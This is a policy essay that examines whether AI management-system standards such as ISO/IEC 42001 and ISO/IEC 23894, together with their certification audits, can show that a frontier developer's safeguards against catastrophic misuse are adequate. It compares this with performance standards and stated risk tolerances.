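# Management-system standards and technical standards as benchmarks of good practice for catastrophic AI risk

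## Kinds of standard and what good practice means

Standards are published documents that set out agreed ways of making, testing or running something. Regulators and courts often consult them when deciding whether a company has taken enough care. The best-known standards for artificial intelligence are ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk. Neither sets a maximum level of risk or a minimum level of performance for protective measures. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such standards can be used to judge precautions against catastrophic harm, or whether that requires technical standards with specified performance levels.

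Suppose a company trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards against that misuse. A regulator asks whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company replies that an independent auditor has certified its AI management under ISO/IEC 42001. The certification shows that the company runs a process for finding AI risks, deciding what to do about them and checking the results, and that someone outside the company has examined that process. The regulator cannot tell from this how often the safeguards stop a determined user, or whether that is often enough.

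Anthropic (2025) claimed less for its certificate than the imaginary developer did, presenting it as independent validation of a framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. The announcement mentions rigorous testing but no result that a test had to reach. CEPA, a policy think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM among the other holders, and points out that the certificate does not guarantee that Anthropic's model Claude cannot be misused. This gap between a sound process and an adequate safeguard comes mostly from how standards bodies divide their work.

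### Who writes standards

CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* describes a standard as "a consensus-built, repeatable way of doing something". Under European Union law, a standard must be adopted by a recognised standardisation body. Compliance is not compulsory, although a customer's contract or a particular law can require it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write most of the international standards that matter here. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, ISO covers most other fields, and they work jointly on information technology, including AI. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), and each chooses which of ISO's more than 250 technical committees to join. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, with national members in 34 countries.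 Those members must adopt every European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write European standards for AI.

A working group of experts produces the first draft, national bodies comment on it, and the committee redrafts until its chair judges that there is consensus. The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required, and no participant has a veto. The draft then goes to national bodies for a vote. ISO requires two-thirds of the committee's voting members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Companies and campaign groups can supply experts and comments, but in Europe only the national members vote, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal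 Vote* guidance. Any number in a standard is therefore one that most of the affected parties could accept, and it may differ from the number that a safety analysis would support.

### Five kinds of standard

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation plans, runs, checks and improves its processes. For example, a factory that meets ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has an environmental policy, targets and regular audits, but the standard does not limit its emissions. ISO/IEC rules bar management-system standards from including "test methods, performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for the products or services of the organisations that use them. The rules also call for these standards to suit organisations of every size and in every relevant sector, and a limit suited to a chemical works would make no sense for a bank. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system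 standard for AI, therefore sets no performance levels. Because the rules apply to revisions too, a committee that wanted such levels could not add them in a new edition and would have to write a different document.

Risk-management guidance gives advice on how to think about risk but sets no requirements to audit against. A school planning a trip could follow ISO 31000, the general guide, by listing what might go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, deciding what to do, and reviewing the plan. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A company can therefore follow ISO 31000 faithfully while protecting mostly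 commercial objectives.

A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, but not what result is good enough. For example, the sun protection factor on a bottle of sunscreen comes from a standard laboratory procedure, so a 30 from one manufacturer is comparable with a 30 from another. The procedure does not determine whether 30 is enough for a day on a glacier.

Substantive technical standards specify what a product must contain or achieve. A prescriptive design standard specifies the construction, such as the shape and spacing of the pins on a British mains plug. An inspector can check these with a ruler, but the standard also excludes better plugs with a different design. A performance standard leaves the construction open and sets a measured quantity, a test method and a pass mark. For bicycle helmets sold in Europe, testers drop a dummy head wearing the helmet onto an anvil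 at a set speed, and the head's peak acceleration must not exceed 250 times the acceleration of gravity. A performance standard works only if someone can measure what matters and the test resembles the accident.

One product can fall under all five kinds of standard, and a single document often combines several. ISO (1976) already described a technical specification as a document that could set levels of performance or safety and include test methods. The table gives an example of each kind for the helmet and a counterpart for AI. The AI entries for test methods, designs and performance levels are illustrations, not published standards.

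| Kind of standard | Bicycle helmet | AI model with safeguards against weapons misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system | How the factory controls quality (ISO 9001) | How the developer manages its AI work (ISO/IEC 42001) |
| Risk-management guidance | Advice on assessing the maker's risks (ISO 31000) | Advice on assessing AI risks (ISO/IEC 23894) |
| Test-method | How to drop the helmet and record the impact | How to measure how often skilled attackers get past the safeguards |
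| Prescriptive design | A minimum width for the chin strap | A separate filter that screens every answer |
| Performance | A maximum acceleration in the drop test | A maximum success rate for attackers in the measured test |

A helmet maker with excellent quality management but no drop test would not know how strong its helmets are. Good management surely makes a strong helmet more likely, but we would need evidence to know by how much, and the effect may be different for AI.

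### Certification and accreditation

ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines certification as written assurance, from an independent body, that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The checks involved depend on what is being certified. To certify a management system, an auditor examines the organisation's records and procedures and talks to its staff. To certify a product, a certifier establishes that the product itself meets its specification, often with laboratory tests. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for product certifiers, states that their aim is to give confidence that a product, process or service fulfils specified requirements. The helmet factory might hold either certificate or both, and a shopper who sees "certified" on a website could easily confuse the two.

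An accreditation body formally recognises that a certifier works according to international standards. ISO does not certify anyone itself, and it notes that certifiers can operate without accreditation. Anthropic got its certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. In Britain, according to CEPA, the national accreditation service accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, making it the first certifier accredited under the service's scheme. Accreditation is a reason to trust that the auditor was competent and independent. It does not add requirements to the standard, so if ISO/IEC 42001 contains no pass mark for a biological-weapons safeguard, neither the certifier nor the accreditation body has had to apply one.

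### Why safety law uses benchmarks

British workplace safety regulation shows what standards are for in law. Employers must reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing each risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further. Doing this from scratch for every ladder and chemical store would be impractical, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), mostly avoids it. Its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, says inspectors can decide the great majority of cases by comparing an employer's precautions with existing good practice.

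Good practice here means precautions that a regulator or court recognises as a satisfactory way of controlling a given risk. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists standards from ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC among the written sources that HSE *may* recognise as good practice, alongside government guidance and industry codes. A published standard therefore becomes good practice only once a regulator or court judges that it satisfies the law for a particular kind of case. HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice, which means controlling risk beyond the legal minimum.

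This saves effort for both employers and the regulator. Bampton (2025) explained in a talk that where good practice fully meets the legal test, the employer no longer needs to take explicit account of the individual risks and costs, although the legal duty remains. The regulator saves the same work and treats similar firms alike. These benefits depend on somebody having already worked out that the recognised precautions are enough for the hazard. Where a new technology has no relevant good practice of its own, HSE expects firms to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, and then to weigh further measures from first principles.

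European law often uses a related benchmark, the state of the art, meaning the level of technical capability and accepted practice at a given time. It advances as engineers improve their methods, even if the relevant standard has not been updated. HSE notes that good practice can also change with technical innovation, falling costs or better knowledge of the hazard. A standard does not change between editions, so in a fast-moving field a company can comply with the latest edition and still be behind the state of the art.

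The European Union gives some standards a defined legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product's conformity has to disprove it. Under the British approach to good practice, the regulator has more room to say that a recognised standard does not fit the case.

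"Harmonised" describes a standard's legal status, not its content. Some of Europe's harmonised standards, such as those for toys, are full of measured limits, while the first one published for the EU's AI Act concerns quality management. Frontier developers currently have no harmonised standard to follow. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models can sign a voluntary code of practice instead, but signing it brings no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute either, because the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

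### What would make a safeguard adequate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI, which is built for a particular task, and that current standards largely predate general-purpose systems. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on an extreme scale, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help that kills very many people. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent a model from causing or enabling severe harm. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, closing the accounts of suspicious users and protecting the model from theft.

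Safeguards are adequate if all these measures *together* bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in a hundred, and each attempt is independent of the others. A user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer also closes the account after five blocked attempts, and the user cannot open another, the chance drops to about 5% with the same filter. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how many people try, how much one answer would help them, and how much risk society should bear, which is a judgement that cannot be made by testing the filter.

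For ordinary products, experience helps correct the standard. When helmets fail, hospitals record the injuries and a committee can tighten the pass mark. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe were 1% a year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time. If it were 0.1%, that would happen about 99% of the time. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help distinguish the two risks, even though one is ten times the other. The record is even less informative for frontier AI, because developers replace their models within months and part of any record would cover models that nobody uses any more. Few people would accept waiting for the first disaster before calibrating the standard.

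HSE has special guidance for activities that lack established good practice or carry a risk of disaster. Its *Expert guidance on risk management* gives petrochemical and nuclear installations as examples of the latter. Where the potential consequences are high, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. Nuclear and chemical engineers can draw on decades of such practice, but frontier AI developers have much less of it. Ziosi and colleagues also find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field of frontier AI. A committee writing a standard for these developers would have to rely heavily on tests of safeguards, records of blocked misuse and expert judgement, and no catastrophe has yet occurred to check these against.

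## What ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 require and what a certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. They sell the text, but India adopted it unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which take up about twelve pages, and four annexes add controls, guidance and background. The same requirements apply to a bank with one chatbot and a company that trains frontier models. The clauses follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that ISO 9001 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 have the same structure.

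### From context to correction

Clause 4, on the organisation's context, requires a developer to work out what its AI systems are for, which outside parties have an interest in them, what those parties need or expect, and which of those needs the management system will address. The developer could list biosecurity researchers as an interested party, record that they want independent tests before every release, and decide not to provide them. The developer also sets the boundary of the management system, which limits what a certificate can cover. Climate change is the only global problem that clause 4 tells every organisation to consider, and clauses 4 to 10 do not mention weapons or catastrophic harm.

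Clause 5, on leadership, requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. They must also make someone responsible for conformity with the standard and for reporting to them on how the management system performs.

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what matters for safety. The developer sets criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It then designs a risk assessment that identifies risks, estimates their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimates their likelihood "where applicable", and compares the results with the criteria. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, and take the findings into account in the risk assessment. A developer whose model can explain how to grow a pathogen would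 therefore find it difficult to leave biological misuse out of its documentation.

Clause 7 requires adequate resources, competent staff and properly kept documents. Under clause 8, the developer must carry out its plans, monitor whether its controls work, and repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when a significant change comes up. For a company that replaces its models within months, this should mean frequent reassessment. Clause 9 lets the developer choose what to measure and how, provided the methods give valid results, but requires internal audits and reviews by senior management. Clause 10 requires the developer to correct any failure to meet a requirement, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar failures elsewhere, and check that any fix worked.

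### Choosing the controls

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. Its Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings, including data and suppliers. Most require the organisation to have a process or a document. For example, a developer that adopts the relevant controls must define how it will test its systems, keep event logs at least while a system is in use, give outsiders a way to report harm, and plan how to tell users about incidents. No control specifies what share of dangerous requests a filter must catch.

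The organisation works out which controls its risks call for, compares them with the 38 in Annex A to check for omissions, and adds others if it needs them. It does not have to adopt all 38. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each control. A hospital that buys a finished AI product might exclude some of the controls on training data because it judged them unnecessary in its risk assessment. A frontier developer could hardly give that reason for excluding the control on testing, but it could include the control and choose a test that is easy to pass.

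A developer can also add controls that Annex A lacks, such as a filter for weapons-related answers. Once the statement of applicability lists them, an auditor can check whether the developer operates them. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could therefore provide outside evidence that a developer follows its frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer will apply. The developer would first have to write the framework's commitments into its management system, which the standard permits but does not require.

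Annex B, which gives guidance on each control, is the part of the Bureau of Indian Standards text that comes closest to a performance standard. It suggests setting release criteria, acceptable error rates, and lower error rates for uses that need more rigour. One of its examples is the F1 score, a single number that combines a system's misses and false alarms. The organisation can choose a target F1 value, but the annex does not propose one.

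The choice of measure can matter as much as the value. Suppose testers send 10,000 requests to a filter, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 10 harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.90. A filter that catches 82 and blocks no harmless requests also scores 0.90. The second filter is more pleasant for customers, but it lets through 18 dangerous requests, compared with 10 for the first. A developer could pick either filter, or a different measure altogether, and still follow the guidance.

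### Who sets the level of safety

Under clause 6.1.1, the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. It "shall establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". The clause contains no number and no procedure for reaching one, and nobody outside the organisation has to agree with the result. Once the organisation has treated its risks, its own designated managers approve "acceptance of the residual AI risks".

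People who work with the standard read it the same way. NIST, the US standards institute, compared its own AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and matched the framework's provision on setting the level of risk management according to "the organization's risk tolerance" to clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3. Speeki, a compliance company, tells clients that the criteria follow from their own risk appetite and that they may use qualitative or quantitative methods as long as the process is consistent and documented. Schellman, the certifier that audited Anthropic, describes assessing likelihood and impact, then comparing the results against risk criteria.

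The standard also defines "effectiveness" relative to the organisation's own plans, as the extent to which it carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. A safeguard that stops 90% of attacks is effective in this sense if the developer planned for 90%.

The standard limits this freedom somewhat. Risk assessments must be able to "produce consistent, valid and comparable results", so a developer cannot invent a new scale for each model. An auditor could object to criteria that accepted every conceivable risk, because they would not distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The AI policy must also commit the developer to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones. If a government set a maximum failure rate for safeguards, a developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 would have to build that limit into its management system. Dhiman says more generally that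 the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, likewise stresses that the standard does not replace legislation. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but its committees wrote a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act.

In some older industries, companies do not choose how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability.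 These thresholds do not specify how much harm is tolerable once the safeguards are in place.

Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and they choose different baselines. One may use its own previous release, and another a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company accepts a small increase over the last release, the total risk could grow a great deal without anyone noticing. Clause 6.1.1 would not prevent a developer from using such a comparison as its risk criterion.

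### ISO/IEC 23894 and the two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 refers its users to ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), for advice on managing AI risk. According to its introduction, ISO/IEC 23894 is meant to be used with ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management. It copies the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice about AI where the drafting committee thought it necessary. For the first three principles of ISO 31000, which concern integrating, structuring and customising risk management, the column for AI guidance contains only "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

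Other parts of the guidance are more specific. They recommend consulting people inside and outside the organisation, who can help decide where a system needs human oversight, and setting up ways to notice emerging risks, because some AI systems adapt while in use. The document also has a section on defining risk criteria and annexes on AI-related objectives and sources of risk. Organisations can tailor how they apply all of this guidance to their own context.

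A company can get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but ISO/IEC 23894 is advice, written with "should" instead of "shall", so it contains no requirements for an auditor to check. It builds on ISO 31000, which ISO describes as guidelines that are not certifiable. The International Accreditation Forum, then the global association of accreditation bodies, ruled out accredited certification to ISO 31000 in IAF's *Certification to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management* (2017) and called any such certification a misuse of the standard. That resolution concerned an earlier edition and did not mention AI, but its reasoning also applies to guidance built on ISO 31000. Outsiders therefore have mostly the developer's own word that it follows ISO/IEC 23894, unless an auditor working on ISO/IEC 42001 looks at the same process.

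ISO/IEC 23894 also takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000, which ties risk to the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51 instead ties risk to harm, meaning injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, whoever suffers it. Guide 51 also defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 refers to criteria that the organisation sets. In a note, ISO/IEC warn that standards define risk in "significantly different" ways and that this often causes confusion.

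The difference matters most when a company could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to everyone else is $100 million a year. The company cannot lose more than its value, so its expected loss is at most $1 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 million a year would be well worth the cost if the company counted the damage to everyone else, but not if it counted only its own losses.

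A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could not simply ignore the larger figure, because its risk assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies. A note in clause 6.1.1 allows organisations to use the Guide 51 definition, but the developer still decides whether to use it and how heavily to weigh outsiders' losses in its criteria. Ziosi and colleagues describe a recognised method called risk-bearing capacity, which sets the limit at what the organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This is sensible for limiting a company's currency losses, but for a pandemic it would give roughly the $1 million answer.

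### How an audit works

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added a companion for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) says is meant to ensure that certifiers are competent and rigorous enough to assess organisations that work with AI.

The first audit has two stages. In stage one the auditors read the main documents, such as the scope, the AI policy and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage two they use interviews and records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Surveillance audits are shorter and cover only part of the system. A company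 that wants to renew its certificate goes through a full reassessment.

Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. Suppose a developer skipped the required risk review for 5% of its model updates, and an auditor checks 20 updates at random. The chance that all 20 were reviewed is about 36% (0.95²⁰). If the developer skipped only 1% of the reviews, the chance is about 82%. An audit is therefore much better at finding a procedure that nobody follows than one that staff occasionally skip under deadline pressure. Occasional lapses still matter because even one skipped review could leave a catastrophic risk undetected.

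Judging by its contents list, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) gives certifiers detailed practical rules, including an annex on how much time an audit must take, several pages of worked examples, and a template for the certificate. More of its wording appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers. Certifiers fill it in by showing which of their own procedures meets each requirement, so accreditation also begins with a review of documents.

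Much of the checklist concerns independence. A certifier may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on AI management systems, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses if the content is generic and publicly available. Certifiers must also have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' revenue. This covers damage caused by a failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to a note, is not product liability cover.

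Under ISO/IEC 42006's independence rules, certifiers may point out opportunities for improvement but must not recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems. This keeps auditors from later checking safeguards they designed themselves, but it also limits the advice they can give. An auditor who thinks a developer's limit on safeguard failures is far too loose may ask how the developer arrived at it, and may report a fault if the developer broke a requirement of the standard. Proposing a better limit, however, would look very much like consultancy.

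The rules on competence are fairly demanding. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, and so must the people who review the audit, decide on certification or handle appeals. Each audit team must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier sets further criteria for each "technical area", and NABCB reproduces examples such as language processing, fraud detection, healthcare and automated vehicles. The examples do not include biological weapons or attacks on a model's safeguards. When a certifier audits a frontier developer, it could treat these as part of the technical area and bring in a specialist, or it could decide that expertise in language processing is enough.

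### What the certificates cover

Anthropic is the clearest example of a frontier developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It announced the certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, so its first audit could not have used the published version of that standard, though later surveillance audits can. The other large certificate holders that CEPA lists are mainly known in this context for selling AI through cloud services and office software.

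The first thing to check in any certificate is its scope. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, if a management system covers only part of a company, "organization" means only that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. A company can therefore get one product line certified and truthfully call itself certified. When AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, the scope was four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Anthropic and others, and Textract, which reads text from scanned documents. A certificate for Bedrock is some evidence of how AWS runs the service, but not of how Anthropic trained the models or tested them for dangerous abilities.

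For a company that trains its own models, a useful scope statement would cover training, since dangerous capabilities arise there. It would also cover models that staff use internally before release, because a model can cause harm or leak before it has customers. The standard allows for both, as it applies to organisations that develop or use AI as well as those that sell it. But a scope worded around a commercial product could leave out months of internal use.

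It is less clear how the standards cover theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or account bans. Annex B of the Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions "model stealing" and data poisoning among the security threats an organisation should identify, but does not specify how strong the protection should be. A developer may deal with theft under a separate ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with its own scope, in which case a reader would need to compare the two certificates.

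An audit can cover safeguards against misuse if the scope includes the system that runs them and the statement of applicability includes them as controls. A reader could not tell this from the certificate alone and would need at least the statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a regulator that wanted to rely on the certificate should ask for the statement first.

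### Two developers with the same certificate

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have the same model, safeguards and written procedures. Each hires skilled testers who make 10,000 attempts to get the model's help with a biological weapon. In each case 40 attempts succeed, so the safeguards fail 0.4% of the time. The developers differ only in one line of their risk criteria, where A accepts at most 1 success in 10,000 attempts and B accepts at most 1 in 100.

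Developer A finds that its safeguards are forty times worse than its limit. It postpones the release, adds a second filter and tests again. Developer B finds that its safeguards are comfortably within its limit. Its managers approve the remaining risk, and the company releases the model that week.

At developer B, the auditor finds risk criteria, test results, a comparison of the two, and the designated managers' approval of the result. At developer A, the auditor finds the same kinds of records with a different outcome. Both companies have met the requirements, and their certificates look the same. If real attackers made 50,000 comparable attempts a year, developer A's limit would allow 5 successes and developer B's would allow 500.

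Developer A also has to do more to get its certificate. If no test attempt succeeds, a company needs about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, assuming that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Developer A, with the stricter limit, therefore faces a hundred times as much testing, as well as the delay and the cost of the second filter. A customer who looks only at the certificates has no reason to prefer it, so over time developer A would have a reason to relax its limit. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to plan changes to the management system and to improve it continually, but it does not forbid them from accepting more risk than they did last year.

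A good auditor would ask developer B why it chose 1 in 100, and an answer that ignored the consequences for society would conflict with clause 6. That question would probably catch a careless developer. But it would not catch one that had considered the question, written three pages on why its model adds little to what attackers can find elsewhere, and reached a conclusion that most biosecurity experts reject. The auditor can check that the three pages exist and that the company followed its own process, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no risk threshold that the auditor could use to reject the conclusion.

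### What a certificate does establish

Within its scope, a certificate is decent evidence that a developer has a basic system for managing risk. An outside auditor has checked that particular people are responsible for the system and report to senior managers, that the company has assessed its risks and the possible effects on society, including foreseeable misuse, and kept the results, and that it has procedures for repeating the assessment when things change. These practices matter at a young company that is growing quickly, where people might otherwise make important safety decisions informally and soon forget the reasons.

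The requirements on faults may be the most useful part. Suppose an employee discovers that a software update switched off a misuse filter for two days. Clause 10 requires the company to switch the filter back on and deal with the consequences, which could mean searching two days of logs for dangerous requests. The company must also look for the cause, check whether other filters have the same weakness, and keep evidence of what it did. An auditor can ask to see that evidence at the next surveillance visit. Annex A also has a control for reporting concerns, and the guidance on it recommends anonymous channels and protection from reprisals. This could matter a great deal if staff know about a danger that managers would prefer not to discuss.

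Studies of firms certified under older standards can help show whether such habits reduce harm. Even if the habits have no measurable effect on safety, the records are useful to regulators. A regulator could ask developer B for its risk criteria, its test results and the approval of the remaining risk. These would show the limit of 1 in 100, the reasons for it and which managers accepted it. The regulator could then tell the company that the limit was too high.

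## Three views on what should count as the benchmark

A regulator can't tell developer B that its limit is too high without some idea of what the limit should be, or at least of how a responsible company would set one. People who work on AI governance disagree about where that idea should come from. On the management view, the benchmark is good risk management, and regulators should mostly avoid fixing levels of safety in advance. On the levels view, nobody can call a safeguard adequate until someone has stated how much risk is tolerable and what the safeguard must achieve. On the reasoned-case view, process standards could serve as the benchmark if standards bodies rewrote them for frontier AI and required each developer to show, with evidence, why its safeguards are sufficient.

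Hardly anyone holds one of these views in pure form. Defenders of the management view accept some fixed rules, and defenders of the levels view also want strong management. Siméon Campos, a leading advocate of stated levels, also co-wrote the main comparison behind the reasoned-case view. The three sides disagree mainly about what a regulator needs to see before it treats a developer's precautions as enough.

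### Requiring good management

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), by a legal scholar and a computer scientist, argues at length for the management view. It uses "guardrails" to mean rules that prescribe or ban particular designs or set mandatory levels of performance, so a maximum success rate for attackers would count as a guardrail. A guardrail protects drivers only if the engineers who install it know where the road goes. The paper compares the management approach to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but requires somebody to keep hold of the other end.

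Coglianese and Crum base much of their argument on how varied AI is. Regulation works by generalising, so a strength test for bicycle helmets makes sense because helmets resemble one another and engineers know how cyclists get hurt. AI models differ in their design, training and data, and people use general-purpose models for many kinds of task. The harms also vary. The examples they discuss include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, social media recommendations that a London coroner linked to a girl's suicide, and an experimental hiring program at Amazon that favoured men. It is hard to imagine a single test that would have caught all of these.

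Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they are meant to address. A regulator might forbid developers to use race as a variable, but a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and a strict ban could stop developers from checking whether it does. Developers usually know more than regulators about how their systems behave, and the systems change quickly. The paper therefore concludes that the law should require developers to find and reduce risks continuously.

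A company would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, write procedures that its engineers must follow, and keep all of this up to date. The law could also require red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. Regulators could read the company's records, and outside auditors could review its plans. In the Arizona crash, the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. Similarly, a reviewer could notice that a frontier developer's testers had attacked its safeguards only in English.

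American regulators already use this approach for food safety, toxic pollution and the security of chemical plants, where sites differ too much for uniform rules, and the paper cites evidence that it has reduced harm in some of those fields. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting that the paper recommends, so a certificate would be a natural way to show that a company meets such a requirement. But the paper proposes regulation, with officials who can demand documents and data. A developer that gets certified voluntarily can choose a narrow scope or let the certificate lapse, which a well-drafted law would not allow.

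The paper acknowledges that good results from management-based regulation are "never guaranteed", and that without continuing oversight companies may produce the required plans only as a formality. Some kind of audit is therefore necessary, and auditors need information about how a company trained and operates its system. The paper also accepts performance tests for narrow uses. An AI-assisted braking system, for instance, should pass the same test as any other brake. Even for chatbots, it would allow a specific rule against a well-specified risk, such as requiring them to give crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves. For more dangerous systems, it suggests stricter management requirements, which could include more disclosure of test results and a regulator's approval of the company's plan.

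These concessions allow for an objection. AI as a whole is too varied for one test, but catastrophic misuse of frontier models is a much narrower subject. Only a dozen or so companies have published policies on it, and most of those policies cover two to four kinds of danger. A request for help with a biological weapon seems about as well defined as a request for help with self-harm. If regulators may prescribe the response to self-harm requests, they could presumably set a minimum standard of protection against biological weapons requests and leave everything else to the company's management.

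Coglianese and Crum answer that the outputs of concern may be too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. This is somewhat persuasive for weapons. An official can check the self-harm rule by typing in the question and reading the reply, but a patient user could split a weapons project into fifty questions, each of which a biology student might ask, and experts could disagree about which answers count as a failure. Whether this rules out a pass mark is an empirical question about how well testers can measure such failures.

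Their proposal to have a regulator approve the plan has a harder problem. Developer B's plan would include its limit of 1 success in 100 attempts, and an official would have to decide whether to approve it. The official could not decide this from the quality of B's management alone, and would need a view of how much risk is tolerable. Without a published level, the official would have to form that view separately for each company, usually knowing less about the system than the company does.

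### Stating how much risk is tolerable

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, begin with that missing level. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They point out that a developer that never states how much risk it accepts still accepts some, because it chooses certain safeguards and no more. Outsiders usually cannot work out how much. If the developer has to write it down, outsiders can dispute it and see whether it has risen since last year.

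The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Ideally this combines probability and severity over a period of time, such as less than a given chance per year of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and attach a probability to it. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. On this view, regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures, and until they do, developers should set and publish their own after consulting the public.

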